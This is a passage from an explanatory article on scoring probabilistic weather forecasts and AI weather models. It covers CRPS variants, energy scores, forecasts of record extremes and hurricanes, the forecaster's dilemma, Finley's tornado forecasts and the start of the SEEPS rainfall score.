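$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{1+s^2}-\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

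The second term is the credit for spread. The plain formula averages over all pairs, including each member paired with itself at a distance of zero, and this shrinks the credit by the factor $1-1/m$. The expected score is lowest when

$$\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}=\frac12\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)^2.$$

For a very large ensemble, the right-hand side is one half and the best spread is 1, as it should be. For a small ensemble, the best spread is well below 1.

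| Members | Best spread $s$ | Expected CRPS with honest spread | Expected CRPS with best spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.5755 | 0.5753 |

With one member, the forecaster does best by giving the median. With two members, she does best with 38% of the honest spread. Even two identical members at the median would score 0.80, better than the honest pair's 0.85. The distortion is negligible for an ensemble of 50, but developers train with two or four members because each extra one requires more computing. A network trained on the plain CRPS would therefore learn to keep its members too close to the average.

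Ensemble size also affects comparisons between finished forecasts. The expected plain CRPS of a reliable ensemble with $m$ members is $1+1/m$ times that of the distribution it samples, which is 5.6% too high for 18 members and 2% too high for 50. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, compared temperature forecasts at UK sites from 18 members of a Met Office physics-based ensemble and 50 members of AIFS-CRPS, without correcting for size. The physics-based ensemble scored better at every lead time except day five. If both ensembles were reliable, its smaller size alone would worsen its score by about 3.5% relative to AIFS-CRPS, so the comparison may understate its lead, and the crossover at day five is uncertain.

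### The fair correction and its weak spot

The statistician Christopher Ferro, one of the co-authors of that comparison, had earlier proposed scores that correct for ensemble size. The fair CRPS averages only over pairs of different members:

$$\mathrm{fCRPS}=\frac1m\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}|x_j-x_k|.$$

This removes the factor $1-1/m$ from the expected score, so the best spread is 1 for any ensemble of at least two members. The score then works even for the tiny ensembles developers use in training.

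With two members, the fair CRPS is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. A forecaster who chose both members together could put one at −20 °C and the other at 60 °C every day and always score zero. The correction therefore assumes that the members are independent draws from the same distribution. A network that receives fresh noise for each member can't arrange them on opposite sides of the outcome. If it made the distribution that wide, both members would often land on the same side, far from the outcome.

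The members of a finished ensemble may not be independent either. FGN takes exactly 14 of its 56 members from each of its four networks, so two of its members are slightly more likely to come from different networks than two independent draws would be. For this reason, Alet and colleagues evaluated the combined ensemble with the plain CRPS, although they had trained each network on the fair version.

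Even with independent members, a problem remains when all but one equal the outcome, because the remaining member can then take any value without changing the fair CRPS. Lang and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely when developers train with less precise numbers to reduce computation. Their "almost fair" CRPS therefore combines 95% of the fair CRPS with 5% of the plain one. The table compares the three versions for a two-member ensemble when the outcome is 11 °C.

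| Members | Plain CRPS | Fair CRPS | Almost fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C and 14 °C | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 10 °C and 14 °C | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 11 °C and 60 °C | 12.25 | 0 | 0.61 |
| −20 °C and 60 °C | 20.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The 5% weight on the plain CRPS weakly discourages absurd members during training, but it also brings back a little of the original bias. For two members in the normal example, the almost fair CRPS favours a spread of 0.95, the same as the plain CRPS would for an ensemble of 40. For four members it favours 0.98.

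The finished AIFS-CRPS often erred in the opposite direction, with too much ensemble spread outside the tropics for several variables, especially the 500 hPa height. Lang and colleagues think this is probably because its forecasts start from states that ECMWF had perturbed to give the physics-based ensemble enough spread. These starting states apparently mattered more than the small bias in the score.

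A large network can also learn too little spread from a fair score. Training matches the spread to the network's errors on past weather, which are usually smaller than its errors on new weather. To counter this, Rasp and colleagues switched off random parts of the WeatherNext 3 network. In training, they switched off the same parts for every ensemble member, so that the network couldn't use the switching as a source of spread. In real forecasts, they switch off different parts for each member, which makes the ensemble wider. They found this important for preserving spread in the larger model.

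### Correct at every point but wrong as a map

The CRPS scores one quantity at one place. In the two-town example, a sensible ensemble has a storm at exactly one town in every member. In another ensemble, a separate coin toss could determine whether each town has a storm, so that a quarter of the members have no storm and another quarter have two. Both ensembles give each town a 50% chance of a storm, so both have a CRPS of 0.25 at each town, even though half the members of the second ensemble are impossible.

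Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, give a version of this example with waves. The real weather is a sine wave with its crests in a random position, and the forecast is an ensemble of eight sine waves, also in random positions. At any one point, the distribution of values is the same whatever the wavelength. Over 4,000 simulated cases, ensembles with the right and wrong wavelengths had the same fair CRPS.

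Their solution is to smooth the forecasts and the outcome, score the smooth maps, then separately score the detail that the smoothing removed. In the sine-wave example, a version with three scales identified the correct wavelength. They then trained a version of AIFS-CRPS with two scales and compared it with one trained on the ordinary pointwise score. The two had almost identical skill in daily forecasts for 2019, but the pointwise version had too much small-scale variability, and the multi-scale version was closer to the reanalysis. The skill scores used a 1.5-degree grid, which removes much of the small-scale detail, so the similar skill is weak evidence that the extra variability was harmless.

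Pointwise training had caused similar trouble in the original AIFS-CRPS. In early versions, excess variability in the 500 hPa height began at small scales and spread to larger ones during the forecast, making the contour lines wiggly. The network adds a predicted change to the current state at every step, so small residual errors can build up. To limit this, the developers first coarsened the current state to a grid of about 2.5 degrees before adding the change. AIFS ENS v2 uses the multi-scale loss instead. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report fewer artefacts in the new version in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, but ECMWF also changed the network's connections and put physical limits on its output, so the improvement can't be credited to the loss alone.

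Pointwise training can still produce good maps if the network's design makes bad ones hard to produce. FGN creates all the differences between its members from 32 random numbers that affect the whole globe, so it can't vary its about 87 million outputs per step independently. Alet and colleagues tested the maps by scoring averages and maxima over areas 120 to 3,828 km across. To do well on these scores, a model has to get the relationships between neighbouring places right. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on averages and 7.5% on maxima, although its training loss included neither.

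Alet and colleagues speculate that with so few random numbers, the easiest way to get every point right is to learn how the points depend on one another. But the design has faults. Some humidity maps have a honeycomb pattern like FastNet's, possibly because 32 numbers are too few and force false links between nearby places. During development, the team also found from the spectra that one of the networks produced unstable forecasts.

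### Noise in GenCast's small scales

GenCast is trained on the whole map at once, but that may not protect it from this problem. In *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, Kim and Yoon describe a test of GenCast's physical realism by a team at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology. The team compared forecasts for the whole of 2021 from GenCast and two physics-based ECMWF systems, an ensemble and a high-resolution model. They examined the energy of the wind at 300 hPa, near the height of the jet stream.

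GenCast did well at large scales, where its ensemble members drifted apart at a realistic rate. But at scales below about 400 km, its energy rose with lead time, while in the physics-based models it fell. GenCast's spectrum also flattened, which is typical of random noise. A scale of 400 km is well within what GenCast's grid can represent, since it covers about 14 grid points.

A high level of small-scale energy could also come from vigorous but realistic weather, so the team split the wind into a part that rotates and a part that spreads out or converges. The two parts have clearly different strengths at some scales in the real atmosphere, but in GenCast they became equally strong at small scales, as they would in random noise. In maps of how sharply the wind energy changes from place to place, GenCast's wind was grainy where the reanalysis had the narrow edges of the jet stream.

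Kim suspects that the noise used in diffusion leaves a trace in the finished forecast. But the team found the same flat spectrum in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS ENS, which ECMWF trains on a CRPS-based loss without diffusion, so diffusion alone can't explain the flat spectrum. Both models use random noise to make their ensemble members differ. GenCast starts each forecast step from noise, while AIFS ENS starts from an atmospheric state and receives noise in its inner layers. Some of that noise may survive in both because neither training method strongly penalises it at scales that contribute little to the total error.

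Garg and colleagues found that probabilistic models keep their small-scale energy, but these results suggest that some of that energy is noise. GenCast's good scores are still evidence of skill at larger scales, where most of the forecast error lies.

### Scoring the whole map at once

The energy score extends the CRPS from single numbers to whole maps. It replaces the distance between two numbers with the distance between two maps, which one calculates by squaring the differences at all grid points, adding them up and taking the square root. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent maps from the forecast and $Y$ is the outcome, the expected score is

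$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

With a single grid point, the energy score is the CRPS. It is strictly proper for the whole map, so only the correct joint distribution gets the best expected score. It separates the two ensembles that the CRPS could not.

| Forecast for the two towns | CRPS at each town | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Storm at exactly one town | 0.25 | 0.35 |
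| Separate coin toss for each town | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Half a storm at both towns | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The coin-toss ensemble's energy score is 21% higher than the correct ensemble's, but the difference nearly disappears on a large map. With 100 such pairs of towns, each with its own storm, the coin-toss ensemble scores only 0.06% worse. The total distance between two maps is then a sum over many places, and it is almost the same whether or not the towns in each pair are linked. A network still gets its best expected score from the correct distribution, but learning that distribution improves the score very little.

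Scoring each pair separately and averaging the results would restore the full 21%. The graph energy score in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* uses this idea. It applies the energy score to each grid point together with its 16 nearest neighbours, then averages over the globe. Two distributions can match in every neighbourhood but differ in how distant places are linked, so the local score may not be strictly proper. The developers therefore added the global energy score with a weight of 0.1.

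The July 2026 paper compares three versions of AIFS-CRPS, on a grid of about one degree, that differ only in their training score: the almost fair CRPS, the global energy score, or the graph energy score with its small global term. All three were trained on reanalysis data for 1979–2020 and produced eight-member forecasts for 2022. The paper examines spectra in a separate set of twelve smaller models with shorter training. In that set, the graph energy score is used only in combination with separate scoring of each scale.

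| Training score | Skill outside the tropics | Skill in the tropics | Small-scale variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost fair CRPS | No clear difference | In between | Poorly controlled |
| Global energy score | No clear difference | Somewhat worse | Poorly controlled |
| Graph energy score | No clear difference | Best | Much better, but tested only with separate scales |

The forecasts ranked in the same order of skill when the researchers evaluated them with the energy scores instead of the CRPS, so training on the global energy score gave no advantage even when forecasts were judged by that score. It also produced spectra no better than those from training on the pointwise CRPS, as the calculation for 100 pairs would suggest.

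Separating the scales made a much larger difference. Every version that did so had more realistic small-scale variability, whichever score it used at each scale. Adding a score for individual waves helped less at first, but gave very similar spectra once the researchers set suitable weights for each range of wavelengths. They chose these weights roughly from the data and did not tune them. The weights may matter at least as much as the choice of score. Larger networks, longer training or a finer grid could change the results.

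Even the global energy score in these experiments covers only one variable at one time. A model could produce a plausible wind map and a plausible pressure map that are inconsistent with each other without worsening its score. To penalize this mismatch, a training score would have to cover several variables and times together, but with so many values the energy score would be even less sensitive to the relationship between any two of them.

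### What propriety guarantees

Under a proper score, a forecaster can't expect to gain by misreporting what the score measures. Propriety doesn't guarantee that the forecast is right about what the score leaves out, such as how conditions in different places are related when the score checks each place separately. It also doesn't make a forecast informative. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gives the climatological probability every day is perfectly calibrated, although she can't tell a stormy day from a calm one.

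Propriety also does little to determine how two wrong forecasts rank. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance, and one forecaster says 0% while another says 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.11, so the forecaster who rules out the storm does better. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this score, the forecaster who said 0% has an infinite expected penalty, and the other has an expected penalty of 0.40. A forecast of 10% is best under both scores, but the two scores rank the wrong forecasts in opposite order.

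No network learns the exact distribution of tomorrow's weather, so the choice between proper scores affects which errors remain after training, as the tropical results of the July 2026 experiment suggest.

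## What does hedging do to forecasts of storms and record-breaking weather?

Damping harms forecasts little on ordinary days and a lot on extreme ones. In the earlier example of a storm that could strike any of ten places, the mean forecast is 90% too low at the place the storm strikes. Extremes are often small features whose location is hard to predict. They are also rare, so errors in forecasting them add little to the average error over all days.

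Heatwaves are larger and their location is easier to forecast, but damping affects them too. Suppose forecasts and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. On days when the outcome is $y$ standard deviations above the mean, a forecast with realistic variability averages $\rho y$. The forecast with the lowest squared error multiplies that forecast's departures from the mean by $\rho$, so it averages only $\rho^2 y$. The table shows the effect when $\rho$ is 0.9 and $y$ is 3.

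| Forecast | RMSE on all days | Average forecast on extreme days | RMSE on extreme days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic ($\sigma=1$) | 0.45 | 2.70 | 0.53 |
| Damped ($\sigma=0.9$) | 0.44 | 2.43 | 0.69 |

The damped forecast is slightly better overall but clearly worse on the extreme days. Even the realistic forecast falls short on those days, because unpredictable chance usually contributes to such extremes. On average, the realistic forecast falls short by 10% of the departure from normal and the damped one by 19%, so both underpredict by more as the event gets more extreme.

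### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models that each produce a single forecast: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, the researchers found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in the reanalysis for 1979–2017. Any value beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can contribute many.

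Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast at most lead times, and all three AI models had lower wind errors. But ECMWF's forecast did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. The results for 2018 followed the same pattern.

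Zhang and colleagues think the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. The equations in a physics-based model have no such cap. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

However, underprediction can grow with the extremity of the event even without a cap on the forecasts. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the record* that this happens even with an ideal mean forecast when days are selected by their outcomes. Suppose the correct forecast distribution for many days is normal, with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The days that turn out hotter than 40 °C average 41.1 °C, so the mean forecast is 3.1 degrees too low on those days. The days above 42 °C average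 42.7 °C, so the shortfall is 4.7 degrees. With a hard cap, each degree of heat beyond the cap would add a full degree of error, but a soft cap is much harder to tell apart from damping.

Damping can't explain the whole result either. It should matter least at short lead times, when correlations are close to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap there. Some of the gap probably comes from the data they used as the truth. They used the reanalysis to identify the records, but in the main comparison they scored only the AI models against it and scored ECMWF's forecast against ECMWF's own analysis. This selection favours cases where the reanalysis happened to read high, and ECMWF's analysis was slightly less extreme for the same heat and cold records.

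Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against the same data. The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts for record-breaking weather in the reanalysis.

| Forecast | Heat (°C), against reanalysis | Heat (°C), against ECMWF's analysis | Wind (m/s), against reanalysis | Wind (m/s), against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF high-resolution | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
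| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, ECMWF's forecast comes first or last depending on which dataset is used as the truth, but for wind it comes first either way. Zhang and colleagues had also compared ECMWF's forecast with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using ECMWF's analysis as the truth for all of them, and ECMWF's forecast still did best. The operational GraphCast had even been trained on those analyses for 2016–2021, which include the test year. So mismatched data doesn't fully explain why the AI models do worse on record cases.

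Smoothing removed nearly all record winds from FuXi's ten-day forecasts. On the coarser grid, the reanalysis had 2,676 wind records in 2020. FuXi forecast 1,096 records two days ahead and only 38 ten days ahead, including any in the wrong place. ECMWF's model forecast too many, with 4,438 two days ahead and 4,681 ten days ahead.

### AI ensembles and record heat

Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because these ensembles learn from the same reanalysis. Two studies from October 2026 tested this. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of 2022 land temperatures from WeatherNext 2, an operational version of GenCast, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

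In three-day forecasts of whether a heat record would occur, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. A statistical correction improved the ECMWF ensemble's score by 14%, which left it behind both AI models. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

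These results use ECMWF's analysis as the truth. When the forecasts were measured against the reanalysis instead, the ranking varied with the score and the time of day, so Wessel and colleagues also checked them against 5,778 weather stations. In forecasts of station records three to three and a half days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores were 7–19% better than the ECMWF ensemble's. But about half the station records were still hotter than any AI ensemble member predicted, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble.

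### Is the problem the training objective or a lack of extreme data?

ECMWF's forecasts help to separate these explanations, because its ensemble and its high-resolution forecast use the same physics. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days the high-resolution forecast was hotter than the ensemble mean more than 80% of the time, and had a much lower error. A lack of training data can't explain the ensemble mean's errors, because the physical model behind it isn't trained on past weather. The ensemble mean does badly on records mostly because it averages many forecasts, although the high-resolution model's finer grid may also account for some of the difference.

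Results from the AI ensembles support the same conclusion for heat. The ensembles learned mainly from the same few decades of weather as the single-forecast models, but they can assign a substantial probability to a record even when their average stays below it. The comparison isn't controlled, because the newer models also differ in design and some trained on more recent years. A better test would train the same network on the same data, once with each kind of loss, then repeat the training without the most extreme events.

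A local record is also a weak test of extrapolation. A temperature unprecedented in London may be common in Madrid, so a network trained on global data has many such days in its training set. A shortage of data is a more plausible problem for events that are rare everywhere. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI model FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included strong ones.

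For heat, then, the training objective seems to explain much of the deficit in single forecasts. The evidence is less clear for wind. In tests by Van Velthoven and colleagues, three of four AI ensembles beat ECMWF's at forecasting wind records two days ahead, but two of those three lost their advantage at long lead times for winds far beyond the old record. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, did worse than ECMWF's ensemble throughout.

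### Hurricane track and intensity

Smoothing harms predictions of a tropical cyclone's strength more than predictions of its position, as GraphCast's forecasts of Hurricane Ian showed. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* describes the same pattern in AIFS Single, where smoothing contributes to accurate tracks but also leads the model to underestimate extremes.

In the 2026 hurricane season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that its five-day errors were as much as 30% lower than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones. The best intensity forecasts came from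 HCCA, a blend of several models that continually corrects for their biases.

The DeepMind model also did well on Hurricane Isaias, which struck the Florida panhandle as a Category 2 storm on 9 October. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that, three days ahead, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. They also favoured a weaker storm than the AI models did, so AI models do not always forecast weaker hurricanes than physics-based models do.

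ECMWF's AI models more clearly underestimate storm intensity. ECMWF's newsletter reports that AIFS has much smaller cyclone position errors than the physics-based model but generally larger intensity errors, because its storms are too weak. Lowry describes AIFS's intensity forecasts in the 2025 season as worse than climatology. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a simple correction that cut the AI model's intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* shows that the prototype brought forecasts of Hurricane Fausto much closer to the observed strengthening, though the timing of the most extreme strengthening remains hard to predict.

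AI weather models predict something about how storms will strengthen, even if their raw winds and pressures understate it. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) finds that even linear corrections can extract useful information about future intensity from AI forecasts, beyond what was in the starting state. This is better evidence than a large improvement from a simple correction, because a correction can remove a constant bias by making every storm stronger, which takes no knowledge of the particular storm.

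Adjusting GraphCast's loss produced stronger hurricanes, but changing the loss may not be enough. Lowry also warns of weak hurricanes in ECMWF's AI ensemble, which trains on a CRPS-based loss. The analyses and reanalyses used for training tend to show cyclones that are too weak, so a network that matches them perfectly can still underestimate real storms. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones trains on a database of historical cyclones as well as global analyses. According to the abstract in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, it gains an average of a day or more of lead time over leading operational models for track, intensity and size. The abstract doesn't separate the effect of the cyclone data from that of the model's design.

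### Scoring only the extreme days

Averages over all days can hide failures on extreme days, but scoring only the extreme days rewards forecasters for overstating the chance of an extreme. Suppose 10 of 1,000 days are extreme, and three forecasters give the probability of an extreme each day. The first always says 100%. The second always says 1%, the climatological frequency. The third, who has real skill, gives 20 days a 40% chance, and 8 of them turn out extreme. She gives the other 980 days a 0.2% chance, and 2 of them turn out extreme.

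| Forecaster | Average Brier score on the 10 extreme days | Average Brier score on all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0 | 0.990 |
| Always 1% | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| Skilled | 0.49 | 0.0068 |

When only the extreme days are scored, the forecaster who always predicts an extreme gets a perfect score, despite her 990 false alarms. This is the forecaster's dilemma, the subject of a 2017 paper by the statistician Sebastian Lerch and colleagues. The Brier score is proper, but it becomes improper when applied only to days selected by their outcome. In effect, the forecaster is then asked for the probability of an extreme given that one happened, which is always 100%.

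The same incentive affects single-valued forecasts. In the earlier example with a mean of 38 °C, a forecaster who knows that only days above 40 °C will count should forecast 41.1 °C every time. A network trained only on such days would learn to do the same.

In a milder case, Wessel and colleagues' statistically corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble missed only 9–16% of heat records, about as few as WeatherNext 2. But it did so partly by giving records too much probability, as only about 72 records occurred for every 100 it forecast. Comparing only missed records would hide WeatherNext 2's clear lead in the Brier score over all days.

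Zhang and colleagues recognised the dilemma and also reported errors over all days. They then compared GraphCast and ECMWF's forecast on cases where both models predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, and ECMWF's forecast still did better. Selecting cases by forecast removes the reward for always predicting an extreme, but this comparison leaves out every record that either model failed to predict. When Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check, which model did better on heat again depended on which analysis was used as the truth.

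### Putting more weight on extremes

A safer method keeps every day and changes what the score measures. The threshold-weighted CRPS uses the same formula as the ordinary CRPS but starts the integral at a chosen threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_t(F,y)=\int_t^\infty\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

To calculate it for an ensemble, one replaces every forecast and outcome below $t$ with $t$ and then computes the CRPS as usual. Suppose $t$ is 40 °C and a two-member ensemble forecasts 38 °C and 42 °C. The first member becomes 40 °C. If the outcome is 43 °C, the members miss by 3 and 1 degrees, an average of 2, and subtracting 0.5 for their spread gives a score of 1.5 degrees. If the outcome is 37 °C, it also becomes 40 °C. The members then miss by 0 and 2 degrees, an average of 1, and the same subtraction leaves a penalty of 0.5 degrees for the member that wrongly forecast an extreme.

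In the example with 1,000 days, suppose every extreme reaches 43 °C and the forecasters know this. The threshold-weighted CRPS is then three times the Brier score. It averages 2.97 degrees for the forecaster who always predicts an extreme, 0.030 for the one who uses climatology and 0.020 for the skilled one.

The score is proper as long as the threshold doesn't depend on the outcome. A record from earlier decades qualifies, but the cutoff for the hottest 1% of days in the test year does not, because nobody could know it in advance. The score is also unaffected by how a forecaster distributes probability below the threshold, so Van Velthoven and colleagues recommend using it alongside the ordinary CRPS.

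They used it to compare four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble in 2022, taking the reanalysis as the truth. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. At ten days, their lead shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

These percentages don't show whether a model predicts records better. WeatherNext 2 scored 21% better than ECMWF's ensemble for heat two days ahead, but about 99% of the gain came from cases in which no record occurred. It had mostly avoided false alarms, which is a different skill from predicting a record. For the other three models, such cases accounted for 54–58% of the gain. For cold more than two local standard deviations below the old record, by contrast, all four AI ensembles scored better than ECMWF's on the events that did occur.

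The heat results also depend on how the physics-based ensemble compares with the reanalysis that defines the records. Heat more than two standard deviations beyond the record occurred only 28 times in the reanalysis, about an eighth as often as ECMWF's ensemble predicted. Wessel and colleagues, using ECMWF's analysis and counting all records, found that the same ensemble gave records too little probability. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that part of the AI lead may come from differences between the physics-based model's climate and the reanalysis.

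### Do single forecasts contain information about extremes?

The potential CRPS, which compares single forecasts after recalibrating them, can also use the threshold-weighted CRPS in place of the ordinary CRPS. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* does this for forecasts of pressure, temperature, wind and rain in 2020. Uniform damping still does not change the score at a fixed threshold.

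Across all grid points, variables and lead times, FuXi had the best score for values above the local 99th percentile in 28.2% of cases, GraphCast in 26.3% and ECMWF's high-resolution forecast in 19.3%. For monthly records, GraphCast beat ECMWF's forecast for every variable and lead time. The rankings changed little as the threshold rose, so the AI models still had an advantage at the extremes.

In real use, the recalibration couldn't draw on the test data, and it can assign probability only to values that have occurred in the past. If it learned from the same archive that defines the records, it would give every new record a probability of zero, and all the models would get the same score. The result therefore shows that the AI forecasts rank the days well in hindsight. Turning that ranking into a useful warning of an unprecedented event would require a different correction.

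The paper also summarises a parallel experiment, co-authored by Zhang, that applied three scoring methods to monthly records in 2022. It compared operational versions of three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, with ECMWF's forecast. All four forecasts started from the same analysis and were scored against it.

| Scoring method | Result for ECMWF's forecast |
|---|---|
| Errors only where a record occurred | Favoured over the AI models |
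| Weighted potential CRPS | Best at short lead times, not consistently ahead later |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | Worst at longer lead times |

The last method still favours forecasts of the mean, as ordinary squared error does. The AI models lost points mostly for missing records, while ECMWF's forecast lost them mostly for false alarms. According to the experiment, the rankings changed mainly because of how strongly the models forecast extremes, and much less because of how well they distinguish record days from other days. It is therefore hard to treat the original record study as evidence that the AI models lack information about extremes.

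### Does Extreme Weather Bench escape the dilemma?

Many forecasters want to know how a model handles particular disasters, which a global average can't show. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) provides a public set of cases from 2020–2024, covering heatwaves, major freezes, severe thunderstorm outbreaks, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of very moist air). Where possible, it compares forecasts with weather station data, storm reports and cyclone records instead of a reanalysis.

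McGovern and colleagues found candidate events in news reports, disaster databases, research papers and lists from the WMO and ECMWF, then used fixed rules to set the events' boundaries. A heatwave needs at least three consecutive days above the local 85th percentile temperature, with short gaps allowed. Starting from a place such as Seattle, a program expands a box one degree at a time until fewer than half the grid points along each edge meet the rule. The scoring also allows a forecast heatwave to peak up to a day early or late, which reduces the double penalty.

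All these cases are events that happened, so a model that always forecast extremes could do well on them. To guard against this, McGovern and colleagues added "marginal" cases. For temperature, these are areas larger than 200,000 km² where temperatures stay between the 16th and 84th percentiles for at least five days. For thunderstorms, they are days with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports in the United States and Canada. The AI models they tested generally overpredicted severe thunderstorms on the marginal days, but all of them beat ECMWF's forecast on the marginal temperature cases.

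The marginal cases would expose a model that forecasts a heatwave every day, but they are less useful for detecting subtler exaggeration. A model could forecast ordinary weather well and still predict a severe heatwave for every warm spell. Near misses, such as a single day at the 95th percentile, are the days most likely to reveal this, but the temperature rules exclude them from both sets. The benchmark also reports the two sets separately, with no rule for weighing a missed heatwave against a false alarm.

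The benchmark has no marginal cases for cyclones or atmospheric rivers. Its 98 cyclones all made landfall, and it evaluates the predicted time, place and strength of landfall. It therefore doesn't penalize a model for forecasting landfall when the real storm stays at sea. Adding storms that stayed at sea would fix this. The first version also scores only single forecasts, though McGovern and colleagues plan to add ensembles and proper scores such as the CRPS.

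## Do rainfall scores designed to resist hedging succeed?

A forecaster who always predicts an extreme does well if only the extreme days count, but can also do well by never predicting one if every day counts equally. In 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. From March to May that year, he had stated twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996) gives the combined results in *The Finley Affair*.

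| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

That November, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a score that gives such a forecaster no credit. It is the share of tornadoes the forecaster predicted minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which she predicted one. Finley predicted 28 of 51 tornadoes (54.9%) and gave false alarms on 72 of 2,752 tornado-free occasions (2.6%), so he scored 0.523. Never forecasting a tornado scores zero (0 − 0), as does always forecasting one (1 − 1), and choosing at random scores zero on average.

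In 1992, Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy called a score equitable if it gives every constant forecast and every random forecast the same expected score when the weather follows climatology. A score without this property can rank one forecaster with no skill above another, and the lower-ranked one could then acquire some skill and still come second.

Peirce's formula, not equitability, determines when a forecaster should predict a tornado. Suppose an event has a climatological frequency $p$ and the forecaster thinks its chance today is $r$. Predicting it raises her expected score in proportion to $r/p$ and lowers it in proportion to $(1-r)/(1-p)$, so she gains on balance whenever $r$ is above $p$. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of Finley's occasions, so under this score he should have forecast one whenever he thought the chance was above 1.8%. If he had issued 500 tornado forecasts and 45 had been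 right, his score would have risen to 0.72, although 91% of those forecasts would have been false alarms.

### How SEEPS works

Many forecasting centres and AI researchers now score rainfall with SEEPS, the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues developed it at ECMWF and described it in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction* (2010). They wanted a score that covered both dry weather and rainfall amounts, did not depend too heavily on a few downpours, and could be averaged fairly over wet and dry regions.

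SEEPS classifies each day as dry, light rain or heavy rain. A day is dry if it has no more than 0.2 mm. The boundary between light and heavy rain varies by place and month so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain. In Europe the boundary is usually between 3 and 10 mm, so "heavy" includes some fairly ordinary wet days.

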